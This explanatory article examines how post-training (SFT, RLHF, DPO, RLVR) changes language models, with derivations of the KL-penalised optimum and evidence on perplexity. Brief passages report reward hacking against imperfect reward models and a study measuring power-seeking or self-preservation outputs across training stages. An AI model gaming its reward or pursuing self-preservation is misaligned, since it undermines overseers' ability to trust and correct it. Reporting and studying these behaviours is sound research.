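# Does RLHF make a language model speak from a limited perspective, and is "next-word prediction" an adequate description of it?

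## What changes when a language model is trained on human feedback?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of existing text across an enormous corpus. This produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model until it answers questions and follows instructions as an assistant. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had trained the system with RLHF.

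Researchers and philosophers disagree about how training on human feedback changes a language model. Some argue that a base model continues any text from anybody's standpoint, while the trained model speaks as a single character who knows some things and not others, so "next-word prediction" no longer describes it well. Others reply that the trained model is still a predictor, but of slightly different text. Part of the confusion arises because many writers use "RLHF" for all of post-training, when strictly it is one stage among several.

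### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The full set of tokens, called the vocabulary, typically has 50,000 to 200,000 members (Barolo 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*).

At each step, the network takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and this list of probabilities is the model's output. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", for which a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". With invented figures, the list might give "Berlin" 0.90, "a" 0.03 and "located" 0.01,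 with the remaining 0.06 spread over all the other tokens. A separate rule, the decoding policy, then picks one token, either the most probable or a weighted random draw. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the step.

Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole text $w$, made up of the tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$:

$$p_\theta(w) = p_\theta(w_1) \cdot p_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdot p_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) \cdots p_\theta(w_n \mid w_1 w_2 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

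Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. The equation is the chain rule of probability, which is exact, so *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) can treat repeated next-token prediction as statistically equivalent to generating the full document. Predicting one token at a time therefore does not by itself make a model short-sighted.

Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over texts from the corpus $\mathcal{D}$:

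$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right]$$

The symbol $w_{<i}$ means all the tokens before $w_i$. With the invented figures above, the loss is $-\log 0.90$, or about 0.11, if the corpus text continues with "Berlin", and about 3.5 if it continues with "a". The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows the preceding text in the corpus. The formula doesn't measure truth or usefulness, so training favors true and useful sentences only to the extent that they are common in the corpus.

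### A base model has no fixed speaker

The pretraining corpus has millions of authors. Dolma, an openly published corpus that Barolo describes, holds three trillion tokens, and 85.3% of it is crawled web pages. To predict this text well, a model has to continue a forum argument in the voice of either party, and an exam paper in the voice of the examiner.

A base model may not answer a question it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. That is a sensible prediction, because the question sometimes appears in quizzes, followed by similar questions.

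In his other example, which uses real output, he gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and John McCain, followed by dated news items about an executive order and a gambling law, the stray label "search:", and an encyclopaedia-style entry for the year 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, produced the answer that George W. Bush was president in 2006, added the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

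Both models gave the right name, but the base model's text doesn't read like someone telling a reader something. It drifts through several kinds of document in one paragraph and includes page boilerplate. One prompt is only an illustration, and the difference between the models may be shrinking. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, notes that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the data mixture and add a "midtraining" phase at the end of pretraining.

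### From base model to assistant

The classic recipe comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts together with good written answers, about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT and about a million for Tülu 3. A template marks each message with a role: system (the developer's instructions), user or assistant. Training then minimises

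$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})\right]$$

where $q$ is a prompt, $a$ is the written answer to it, with tokens $a_1$ to $a_m$, and the average runs over the collected examples. This is the pretraining loss again, except that developers usually mask the prompt, so that the model learns to predict answers and not questions. When somebody later chats with the model, the software ends the text with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

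Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already does much of what the public credits to RLHF. In a practice exercise, Lambert fine-tunes a base model of about a billion parameters on a small set of human-written answers. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred updates, without any human having compared its outputs, it gives concise answers and then stops.

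Next, people compare the model's responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes experiments at Anthropic in which crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and saw two possible responses at each turn. They chose the better response when the goal was to collect data on helpfulness, but for harmlessness they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

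From such choices developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns a single number, $R(q, a)$, for answer $a$ to prompt $q$. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer $a$ to a rival answer $b$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}, \qquad g = R(q, a) - R(q, b)$$

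Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. Training raises the probability that this formula gives to the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model as judge. The language model writes complete answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

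$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\,a}\left[R(q, a) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(a \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)}\right]$$

where the average runs over the training prompts and over the answers that the model itself writes to them. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. Averaged in this way, it measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Developers need some such brake because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and an unrestrained optimiser will find text that scores well and reads badly. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training the reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL distance.

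Under this objective, the model generates its own response, which is scored as a whole. There is no target text, whereas SFT penalises the model for failing to predict a written answer. Text by other authors affects training only through the reference model, but that influence is still strong because the policy that maximises $J$ is a reweighted version of the reference model.

Some differences in how developers train on human feedback matter for the argument. OpenAI mixed pretraining into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage to stop its scores on other evaluations from falling, so the model was trained on next-token prediction and the reward at the same time. Developers of many open models replace the reinforcement learning stage with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from the same objective but trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a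 separate reward model. The models whose intermediate versions outsiders can examine, such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, were trained partly with DPO, so much of the stage-by-stage evidence about "RLHF" is evidence about DPO.

The newest major stage is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program replaces the reward model. The program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. The model tries each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. SFT usually goes through its data once or twice, whereas RLVR may return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, many developers drop the KL penalty, so the model can move further from its starting point. DeepSeek R1, the open model that popularised the method in 2025, used about 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement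 learning, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, but Lambert reports that reinforcement learning's share has grown quickly since.

| Stage | What the training signal is | Next-token loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The token that really comes next in the corpus | Yes |
| SFT | The next token of a written answer | Yes, on the answer only |
| Reward model | Which of two answers a person preferred | No |
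| Reinforcement learning in RLHF | The reward model's score, less the KL penalty | No, unless developers mix pretraining in |
| DPO | A preferred answer set against a rejected one | No |
| RLVR | A checker's verdict | No |

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) models supervised fine-tuning as a series of model versions whose cross-entropy to a target distribution never rises, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a series whose expected reward never falls. Real pipelines can combine the two. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, kept the best of its outputs, fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples with the ordinary next-token loss, and then returned to reinforcement learning. In the fine-tuning step the model was predicting text again, but much of that text was model output selected by a filter.

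### The two claims

The first claim is that the trained model speaks from a limited perspective. It speaks as one character, usually called the Assistant, whereas a base model would speak as whoever the text required. The claim is also that this character knows about some things and not others, and that its answers are consistent with those limits.

Having a consistent character and tracking one's own knowledge are separate properties. A model might keep the same manner throughout while bluffing about everything, or track its own knowledge rather well while often changing character. The two are related because what a speaker knows depends on who is speaking. When a base model continues a treatise by a medieval physician, a correct prediction includes the physician's mistakes, regardless of what the network has stored about medicine. What "the speaker" knows therefore changes with each document.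 Once there is a default speaker, the question of what it knows has a stable answer, and training can bring that answer closer to what the network has stored or move it further away.

The second claim is that "next-word prediction" no longer adequately describes the trained model. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue for this in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* by looking at how functions change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers refined it as one. WD-40 remains a water displacer, although people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it for that purpose. Fine-tuning and RLHF optimise a model for answering and advising, so on this argument its function has changed, as Play-Doh's did. They quote the opposite view from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what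 these systems do. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still defines a language model as "a machine that predicts the next token".

The Play-Doh argument is stronger for some stages of training than for others. Reinforcement learning replaces the goal of prediction. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also optimises a model for answering, but it does so by training the model to predict answers. Someone who defends "next-word prediction" as a description could accept this account of SFT without changing their view.

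### Three senses of "it predicts the next word"

Shanahan and his critics may both be right, because "next-word prediction" can refer to the form of a model's output, the objective it was trained on, or the computation inside it.

"Next-word prediction" describes the output format of every model discussed so far. A base model, a chat assistant and an RLVR-trained reasoner all return a probability for each possible next token. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that each call is still next-token prediction even when software runs the model in a loop, executes its outputs as commands and feeds the results back. Post-training doesn't change this format, so the format cannot show whether post-training has changed what the model is. Strictly, though, the output is a set of probabilities for choosing the next token, and whether they also predict anything depends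 on how the model came to produce them.

RLHF changes the training objective. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is trained to predict an actual next token, so its probabilities are estimates of how some body of text continues. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for what it writes, which turns those probabilities into something closer to dispositions to act. Lin doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of probabilities when describing current models as next-token predictors "trained by cross-entropy minimization". That phrase describes a base model exactly, but it covers only part of the training of a model that has been through RLHF. Lin in effect grants this a few lines later by saying that RLHF alters the learned distribution, and adds that it does so by changing the same weights that hold the model's knowledge rather than by adding a detachable filter.

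Millière and Buckner list a language model's learning objective, behaviour and internal representations as separate kinds of evidence. They call it the "Redescription Fallacy" to argue directly from a deflationary description of a system to a limit on its abilities. A piano can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. Similarly, we can't infer what a network computes to predict the next token just from the fact that it was trained to do so. Finding out requires experiments on the internals of trained models. Even if these revealed complex mechanisms, that would not show that RLHF created them, since they may have formed during pretraining.

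### Which stage made the difference?

Much of the evidence on both claims has the same weakness. Researchers compare a base model with a finished chat model and attribute the difference to RLHF, but the difference reflects the combined effect of SFT, preference training, RLVR and whatever else the developer did. In commercial products, it also reflects hidden instructions and cautious decoding settings, which Lin notes help create the familiar assistant voice. Researchers often have no choice because most developers do not release the versions in between, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) observes, with Llama 3 as its example.

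In models whose intermediate versions are public, the training stage that changes the model most depends on what is measured and sometimes on the model's size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 a recall test and found that nearly all of the improvement came from SFT. The base model failed 194 times in 400, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured how much each stage narrows the model's range of possible continuations. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT cut that range by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, but in the 13-billion version DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT.

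Later stages can also have the largest effect. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that confidently stated errors made up 1.16% of answers after SFT, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after RLVR. Different stages can have opposite effects. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested OLMo 3 for outputs that suggest the pursuit of power or self-preservation as a means to other ends. The rate rose from 25% after SFT to 38% after DPO and 46% early in RLVR, but the finished model's rate was below the SFT level. Comparing only the SFT version with the finished model would show the decrease but miss the earlier increase. The test has only 76 items, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits that Tülu 3 models had learned from their SFT data. DPO and RLVR strengthened some and weakened others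 in ways the researchers could not predict, and generally did not remove them.

Even a full set of checkpoints does not isolate a cause, because each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. *The Alignment Paradox* calls its sequence a "causal ladder", but a single sequence cannot support that causal claim. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses a better design. It trains models along five routes: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), and SFT then both methods, in each of the two orders. Comparing the routes shows what a stage adds and whether its place in the order matters.

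Early Anthropic work comes closer to isolating the effects of RLHF in the strict sense than most later work. Bai and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning on written answers. They started from a model trained to behave as if it had been given a fixed prompt, a step they liken to simple prompting, and did the rest of the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Such tests are now rare because, according to Lambert, modern RLHF-trained models always go through instruction fine-tuning first.

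## Is a model trained for reward still a predictor?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for what it writes, but the KL penalty in RLHF also penalizes the model for diverging from the reference model it started from, which is a predictor. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, an exact formula would relate the trained model to that predictor. Some people take the formula to show that the trained model is still a predictor, while others accept the formula but call the model an agent.

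### The optimum of the RLHF objective

In shorter notation, the RLHF objective for a single prompt $q$ is

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[R(q,a)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL term is the average of $\log (p/p_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $p$. Suppose for now that $p$ can be any assignment of probabilities to complete answers, whether or not a real network could produce it. Multiply each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divide by the total $Z$ so that the results sum to one:

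$$p^*(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{R(q,a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(q,a) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(a \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in $J$ cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The divergence in the second term is zero when $p$ equals $p^*$ and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026) gives a similar proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and concludes from it that maximising penalised reward is the same task as matching a target distribution.

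The formula multiplies the odds between any two answers by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the gap between their rewards, so answers with equal rewards keep the odds that the reference model gave them. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after training. Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small.

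### A worked example

Suppose a base model is given a hard question. It has a 0.5 probability of continuing with a wrong guess, 0.3 of adding another question, as if the text were a quiz, and 0.2 of writing "I'm not sure". The rewards for these continuations are 0, −1 and 1, respectively.

At $\beta = 0.5$, the three multipliers are $e^{0} = 1$, $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{2} \approx 7.39$. The products are 0.5, 0.041 and 1.478, which add up to about 2.02. Dividing by that total gives roughly 0.25, 0.02 and 0.73. Other values of $\beta$ give quite different models:

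| $\beta$ | Wrong guess | Another question | "I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.000000003 | 0.9999 |

The larger the penalty, the closer the trained model stays to the base model's predictions. At $\beta = 10$ its forecast is nearly the same as the base model's. At $\beta = 0.1$ its output barely reflects the base model's estimate that a wrong guess is two and a half times as likely as "I'm not sure".

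The value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the starting model. Dymetman works through a case where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the optimal model to be right 90% of the time, $\beta$ must be about 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

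### Reward as evidence

The formula for $p^*$ has the same form as Bayesian inference, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to get a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence and $p^*$ as the posterior. On this reading, RLHF approximates a Bayesian update of the original predictor.

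Korbak and colleagues argue that the divergence penalty is essential to the method. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on whichever text scores highest, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, a failure they call distribution collapse. They add that reinforcement learning without the divergence penalty degenerates, while methods that minimise a similar divergence without reinforcement learning get comparable results. They infer that the divergence accounts for RLHF's success and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models.

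The Bayesian reading is literally true in one case, when $\beta = 1$ and the reward $R$ is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then $e^{R}$ is that probability, and the optimum is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. A model that matched this optimum would be predicting what the original model would have written, if we kept only the inoffensive texts.

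In the worked example, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves $p^*$ unchanged and turns the rewards into −1, −2 and 0. These correspond to a reader who approves of a wrong guess with probability $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, of another question with probability 0.14, and of "I'm not sure" always. The row for $\beta = 1$ gives what the base model would write, given that this reader approved. For $\beta = 0.5$, two such readers must approve independently, and for $\beta = 0.1$, ten must. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same point in terms of belief, where a weak penalty amounts to taking the reward as absolute truth and a strong one amounts to a modest update.

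In general, the "evidence" in Korbak and colleagues' argument is the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. Nobody has observed this, and the algebra works equally well for a reward that counts how often the letter "e" appears.

A reward model trained on human choices carries information about readers. Under the preference formula from the previous section, $e^{g}$ is the odds that a person prefers one answer to another, so at $\beta = 1$ the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by a person's odds. This information has no bearing on what the author of a given document wrote next, which is what a base model estimates. For example, whether a quiz continues with another question doesn't depend on what raters think of quizzes. The posterior therefore forecasts a joint event, in which a writer produces a text and a judge approves it, and that event happens only if somebody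 sets up the judging.

Korbak and colleagues present their account as preliminary. It doesn't explain Bai and colleagues' observation that reward grows with the square root of the KL distance, and it offers little guidance on how to set up training.

### A slightly skewed corpus

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, reaches a similar view without the mathematics. His example is the prompt "Boris Frump is a", about an invented, divisive politician. A raw model might be equally likely to continue with high praise or a crude insult. After RLHF with raters who favour neutrality, it continues with something like "a well-known politician". In Shanahan's account, the raw model generates words that are likely to come next in human text, and the tuned model generates likely next words that raters would also approve of. He considers the tuned model still a model of human language,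 "albeit one that has been slightly skewed". He suggests that it is equivalent to a raw model whose training corpus also included enough texts by raters and users to outweigh the less favoured examples.

The worked example shows how much text that could take. Nothing is removed from the corpus, so the added texts have to dilute the unwanted ones. For every original text that contains this prompt, someone would have to add about two texts to reach the probabilities for $\beta = 1$, about 14 for $\beta = 0.5$, and about 97 million for $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, "slightly skewed" is no longer a fair description. Shanahan's picture suits strong penalties and prompts on which the reference model already writes what raters like.

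He also reverses the comparison. With an enormous number of raters and an enormous amount of time, RLHF could start from random tokens and end with something like a conventionally trained model, so the finished product matters more than the process. This is the opposite of the Play-Doh argument, which is based on what a thing was historically refined for.

The thought experiment needs very unusual raters, though. If every sequence of tokens starts out equally likely, the optimum is proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, and it equals the distribution of human text only if each text's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its frequency, plus a constant. The raters would have to score even spam, spelling mistakes and page boilerplate by how common they are, so raters who preferred better text would produce a different model.

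### An agent that acts in text

Some writers on AI alignment argue instead that a model trained for reward is better thought of as an agent that acts in a world of text and steers it. They argue that reward training uses a base model's forecasting machinery to push text towards endings that score well. The number the trained model assigns to a token then combines how likely the token is with how good it is, and the model can no longer accurately infer what the original distribution contains. These writers can also accept a description of the same model as a predictor that has updated its beliefs far too much, because they see no sharp line between prediction and action.

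The formula for $p^*$ bears out the talk of steering. Applying the chain rule to it gives the probability of each token of an answer:

$$p^*(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}) = p_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}) \cdot \frac{V(a_{\le i})}{V(a_{<i})}$$

Here $V$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer from that point. A token gains probability if high-reward endings tend to follow it. For example, when apologies score well, the first word of an apology becomes more likely, even though only the finished answer is scored.

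An agent theorist would call $V$ the value of a position, like the value a chess program gives a board. A Bayesian would call it, up to a constant, the probability that the finished answer will win approval, given how it begins. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this equivalence and notes that it was already known in research on "control as inference", which treats decision-making as a kind of inference. The mathematics of the optimum therefore gives no reason to prefer one reading to the other.

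The claim about lost inference is partly right. At the exact optimum, someone who knew the reward and $\beta$ could recover the original forecast by dividing each probability by its multiplier and rescaling. With the $\beta = 0.5$ figures, this returns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$ the method would fail in practice, because "another question" has a probability of about three in a billion and a tiny error in the network's output would swamp it. Users also rarely have the reward model. How much accuracy real models lose on ordinary text has to be measured.

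However, a model can become less accurate about the original text without becoming an agent. A model fine-tuned on legal contracts would probably get worse at predicting forum posts, but it would still be a predictor. Looking ahead to a score doesn't show that a model is an agent either, because ordinary next-token training on a large enough sample of answers drawn from $p^*$ would lead to the same probabilities, including the look-ahead. At the optimum, no test of the model's outputs could distinguish the agent from the predictor. Any difference has to come from the ways real training misses the optimum.

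### Weak penalties and missing ones

*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system for reasoning models, is one of the RLVR recipes that drop the penalty. The paper argues that RLHF is meant to change behaviour without moving far from the initial model, but a model that learns long chains of reasoning may move a long way, so the restriction isn't needed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. In *AGPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 77.2% of one set of problems at the first attempt with no penalty and 76.3% with $\beta = 0.001$. The gain is small, and training for hundreds of steps without the penalty led to a noticeable decline.

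*Euston* (2026) keeps a penalty of 0.001 and gives a reward of 1 for a correct "True" or "False" and 0 otherwise. Under the formula, these values multiply the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by $e^{1000}$, a number with more than 400 digits. The formula only roughly matches this training, because the algorithm rescales rewards within each batch of attempts. Still, a penalty this weak hardly restrains the optimum, so how much of the predictor remains depends on the starting point, the algorithm and when training stops.

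For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with all its wrong answers removed and the odds among its right answers unchanged. This fits the view that the trained model is still a predictor, since the target is what the reference model would have written, given that the answer was right. The result no longer holds when $\beta$ is exactly zero, because a model that always gives the same correct answer then scores as well as one that keeps the full variety, and infinitely many models tie for best.

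Even with a penalty, a real network may be unable to reach the target. Dymetman illustrates this with a model small enough to compute exactly. It generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The starting model produces valid sequences about 35% of the time. The model in training generates the third token based only on the second, so it cannot learn the rule directly.

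He then compares two ways of training this model. Fitting it to the ideal filtered distribution with a loss equivalent to next-token prediction keeps much of the variety, but only about 39% of its sequences are valid. Maximising the penalised reward at $\beta = 0.1$ makes nearly all of them valid by putting 97% of the probability on one sequence, the first token repeated three times. Both methods use the same network and nearly the same ideal target, since $\beta$ is small but not zero. Yet fitting produces a mediocre predictor of the filtered text, while maximising reward produces a model that reliably passes the check. This undermines the claim that reward training is equivalent to training on an altered corpus. The model is a toy, however, and Dymetman offers the collapse as a qualitative prediction about larger models, with no guarantee.

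Some developers keep the penalty but change the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces it with a recent version of the model being trained, because otherwise the penalty eventually dominates and learning slows. Each replacement lets the model move further from the original. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), if every round reached its optimum, the result after $i$ rounds would be the same as with a single penalty of $\beta/i$. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ would thus be equivalent to $\beta = 0.1$, the last row of the worked example's table. In experiments, resetting the reference worked better than lowering $\beta$ on the matching schedule, even though the two methods have the same ideal endpoint. The resulting model therefore depends on the path of training, while the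 formula for $p^*$ describes only the endpoint.

Removing the penalty harms models in ways one would expect if the penalty had been preserving the original predictor. *APO* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that without the penalty they learned to reason faster but forgot earlier knowledge and did worse on general benchmarks. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, a run without a penalty lost variety in its outputs early and stopped improving. A run in which the penalty started at $\beta = 0.005$ and reached zero after 80 steps kept improving for longer.

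A model trained without a penalty doesn't necessarily move far from the reference model, though, because it starts from that model's weights and training can reinforce only answers that it writes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. *FIPO* (2026), which builds on DAPO and so uses no penalty, reports that at over 98% of generation steps the trained model's probabilities are identical to the base model's, with the changes concentrated at a few critical tokens. That is good evidence that training leaves most of the predictor intact, but a few different tokens can change the rest of a text. In a 1,000-token answer, 2% of the steps is 20 tokens, and one of them may determine whether the model gives up or tries another method.

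### Can anyone test for a corpus that does not exist?

One can still describe a model trained for reward as a next-word predictor by saying that it predicts a corpus nobody has written. This claim is testable only if someone specifies the corpus without consulting the trained model. Otherwise it is empty, because any model that assigns probabilities to text, including a broken one that writes "the" forever, perfectly predicts the text it would itself generate.

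For supervised fine-tuning, the corpus that the model predicts is easy to specify, because the target texts exist. For RLHF with a known penalty, the formula for $p^*$ specifies the corpus, and researchers can check its consequences. If they plot the logarithm of $p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}}$ against the reward for many answers to one prompt, the points should fall on a straight line with slope $1/\beta$. Answers with equal rewards should keep the same odds relative to each other as they had under $p_{\text{ref}}$. With right-or-wrong rewards, the chance of a right answer should not fall on any training problem.

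The last of these is a problem for the view that an RLVR model is still a predictor. Dymetman cites growing evidence that RLVR models do better than their base models on a single attempt but can do worse when both get many attempts, so the trained model misses some problems that the base model would eventually solve. Reweighting by reward cannot have that effect. The evidence isn't decisive, because the objective averages only over training prompts and doesn't define the imaginary corpus for any others, while benchmarks normally use problems from outside the training set.

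*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* tests the idea more directly. It defines language drift as the KL divergence from human text to the model's text, and proves that SFT keeps drift below a fixed limit because it trains the model to match target texts. RLVR that rewards only the final answer has no such limit, since the reasoning before the answer can take any form.

Another theorem in the paper is that maximising reward pushes drift towards infinity. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because humans sometimes give wrong answers, and a model that merely stopped giving them would be infinitely far from human text by this measure. The KL penalty measures distance in the other direction, and by that measure Dymetman's filtered model is only $-\log A$ away from a reference model that is right with probability $A$. If the reference model is right one time in ten, the distance is about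 2.3 nats.

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. The researchers trained each of three small base models on school mathematics problems, five times with RLVR and five times with SFT. To measure drift, they showed parts of a model's reasoning to other models, without the question, and checked how well those models could guess the original model's final answer. For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning learned through RLVR was harder to follow than reasoning learned through SFT, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. Other RLVR runs of the same model also found it harder to follow, which suggests that the runs had drifted in different directions. Qwen's reasoning, however, stayed as readable after RLVR as after SFT. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer.

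If different runs from the same starting model, on the same problems, produce different models, then the starting model and the reward do not determine a single imaginary corpus for the trained model to predict. We would have to infer a separate corpus from each finished model, and the claim that the model predicts that corpus could not be tested. For Qwen, "the base model, reweighted" remains a fair description. The result is suggestive at best for the much larger models people use, because the study covered only models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, used a single dataset, and measured drift indirectly, through ease of guessing.

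## How well does the trained model still predict ordinary text?

Nothing in reward training pushes a model to keep predicting other people's writing, except the KL penalty where developers use one. Researchers can measure how much of this ability remains by comparing the probabilities that a base model and its post-trained version assign to the actual next tokens in the same documents. The post-trained version usually does worse. Its own writing also tends to be less varied, although RLHF is only one of several causes.

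### Perplexity before and after post-training

The standard measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 4 predicts as well, on average, as one that always narrows the next token down to four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) explains that software can use a model's probabilities to store a text in fewer bits, so perplexity also measures compression. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to two bits per token, and a perplexity of 8 to three.

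In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 with two assistants built on it, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and the open model OLMo with its RLHF version. They measured how well each model predicted nine collections of text. Three were typical pretraining material (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two were published after the models were developed (BBC news and scientific papers), one was a set of instructions with answers, and three were chat conversations. The assistants consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, even on the chat data. Because the assistants had gone through both SFT and preference training, the increase includes the effects of both.

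Li and colleagues conclude from the chat result that RLHF models must be doing something other than modeling the distribution of assistant conversations. They are right, but the data makes the result less surprising. Two of the three chat collections are Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The harmlessness data contains harmful replies that crowdworkers picked, and a model trained to avoid such replies should predict them badly. The conversations also include the crowdworkers' own messages, which SFT usually excludes from the loss.

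*A + B* (2024) reports the perplexity of Llama 2 13B on six domains of the Pile, an open pretraining corpus. The average was 4.7 for the base model and 8.9 for the chat version. Perplexity rose from 3.7 to 5.3 on general text but from 3.5 to 14.8 on financial text, where the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 29% to 7%.

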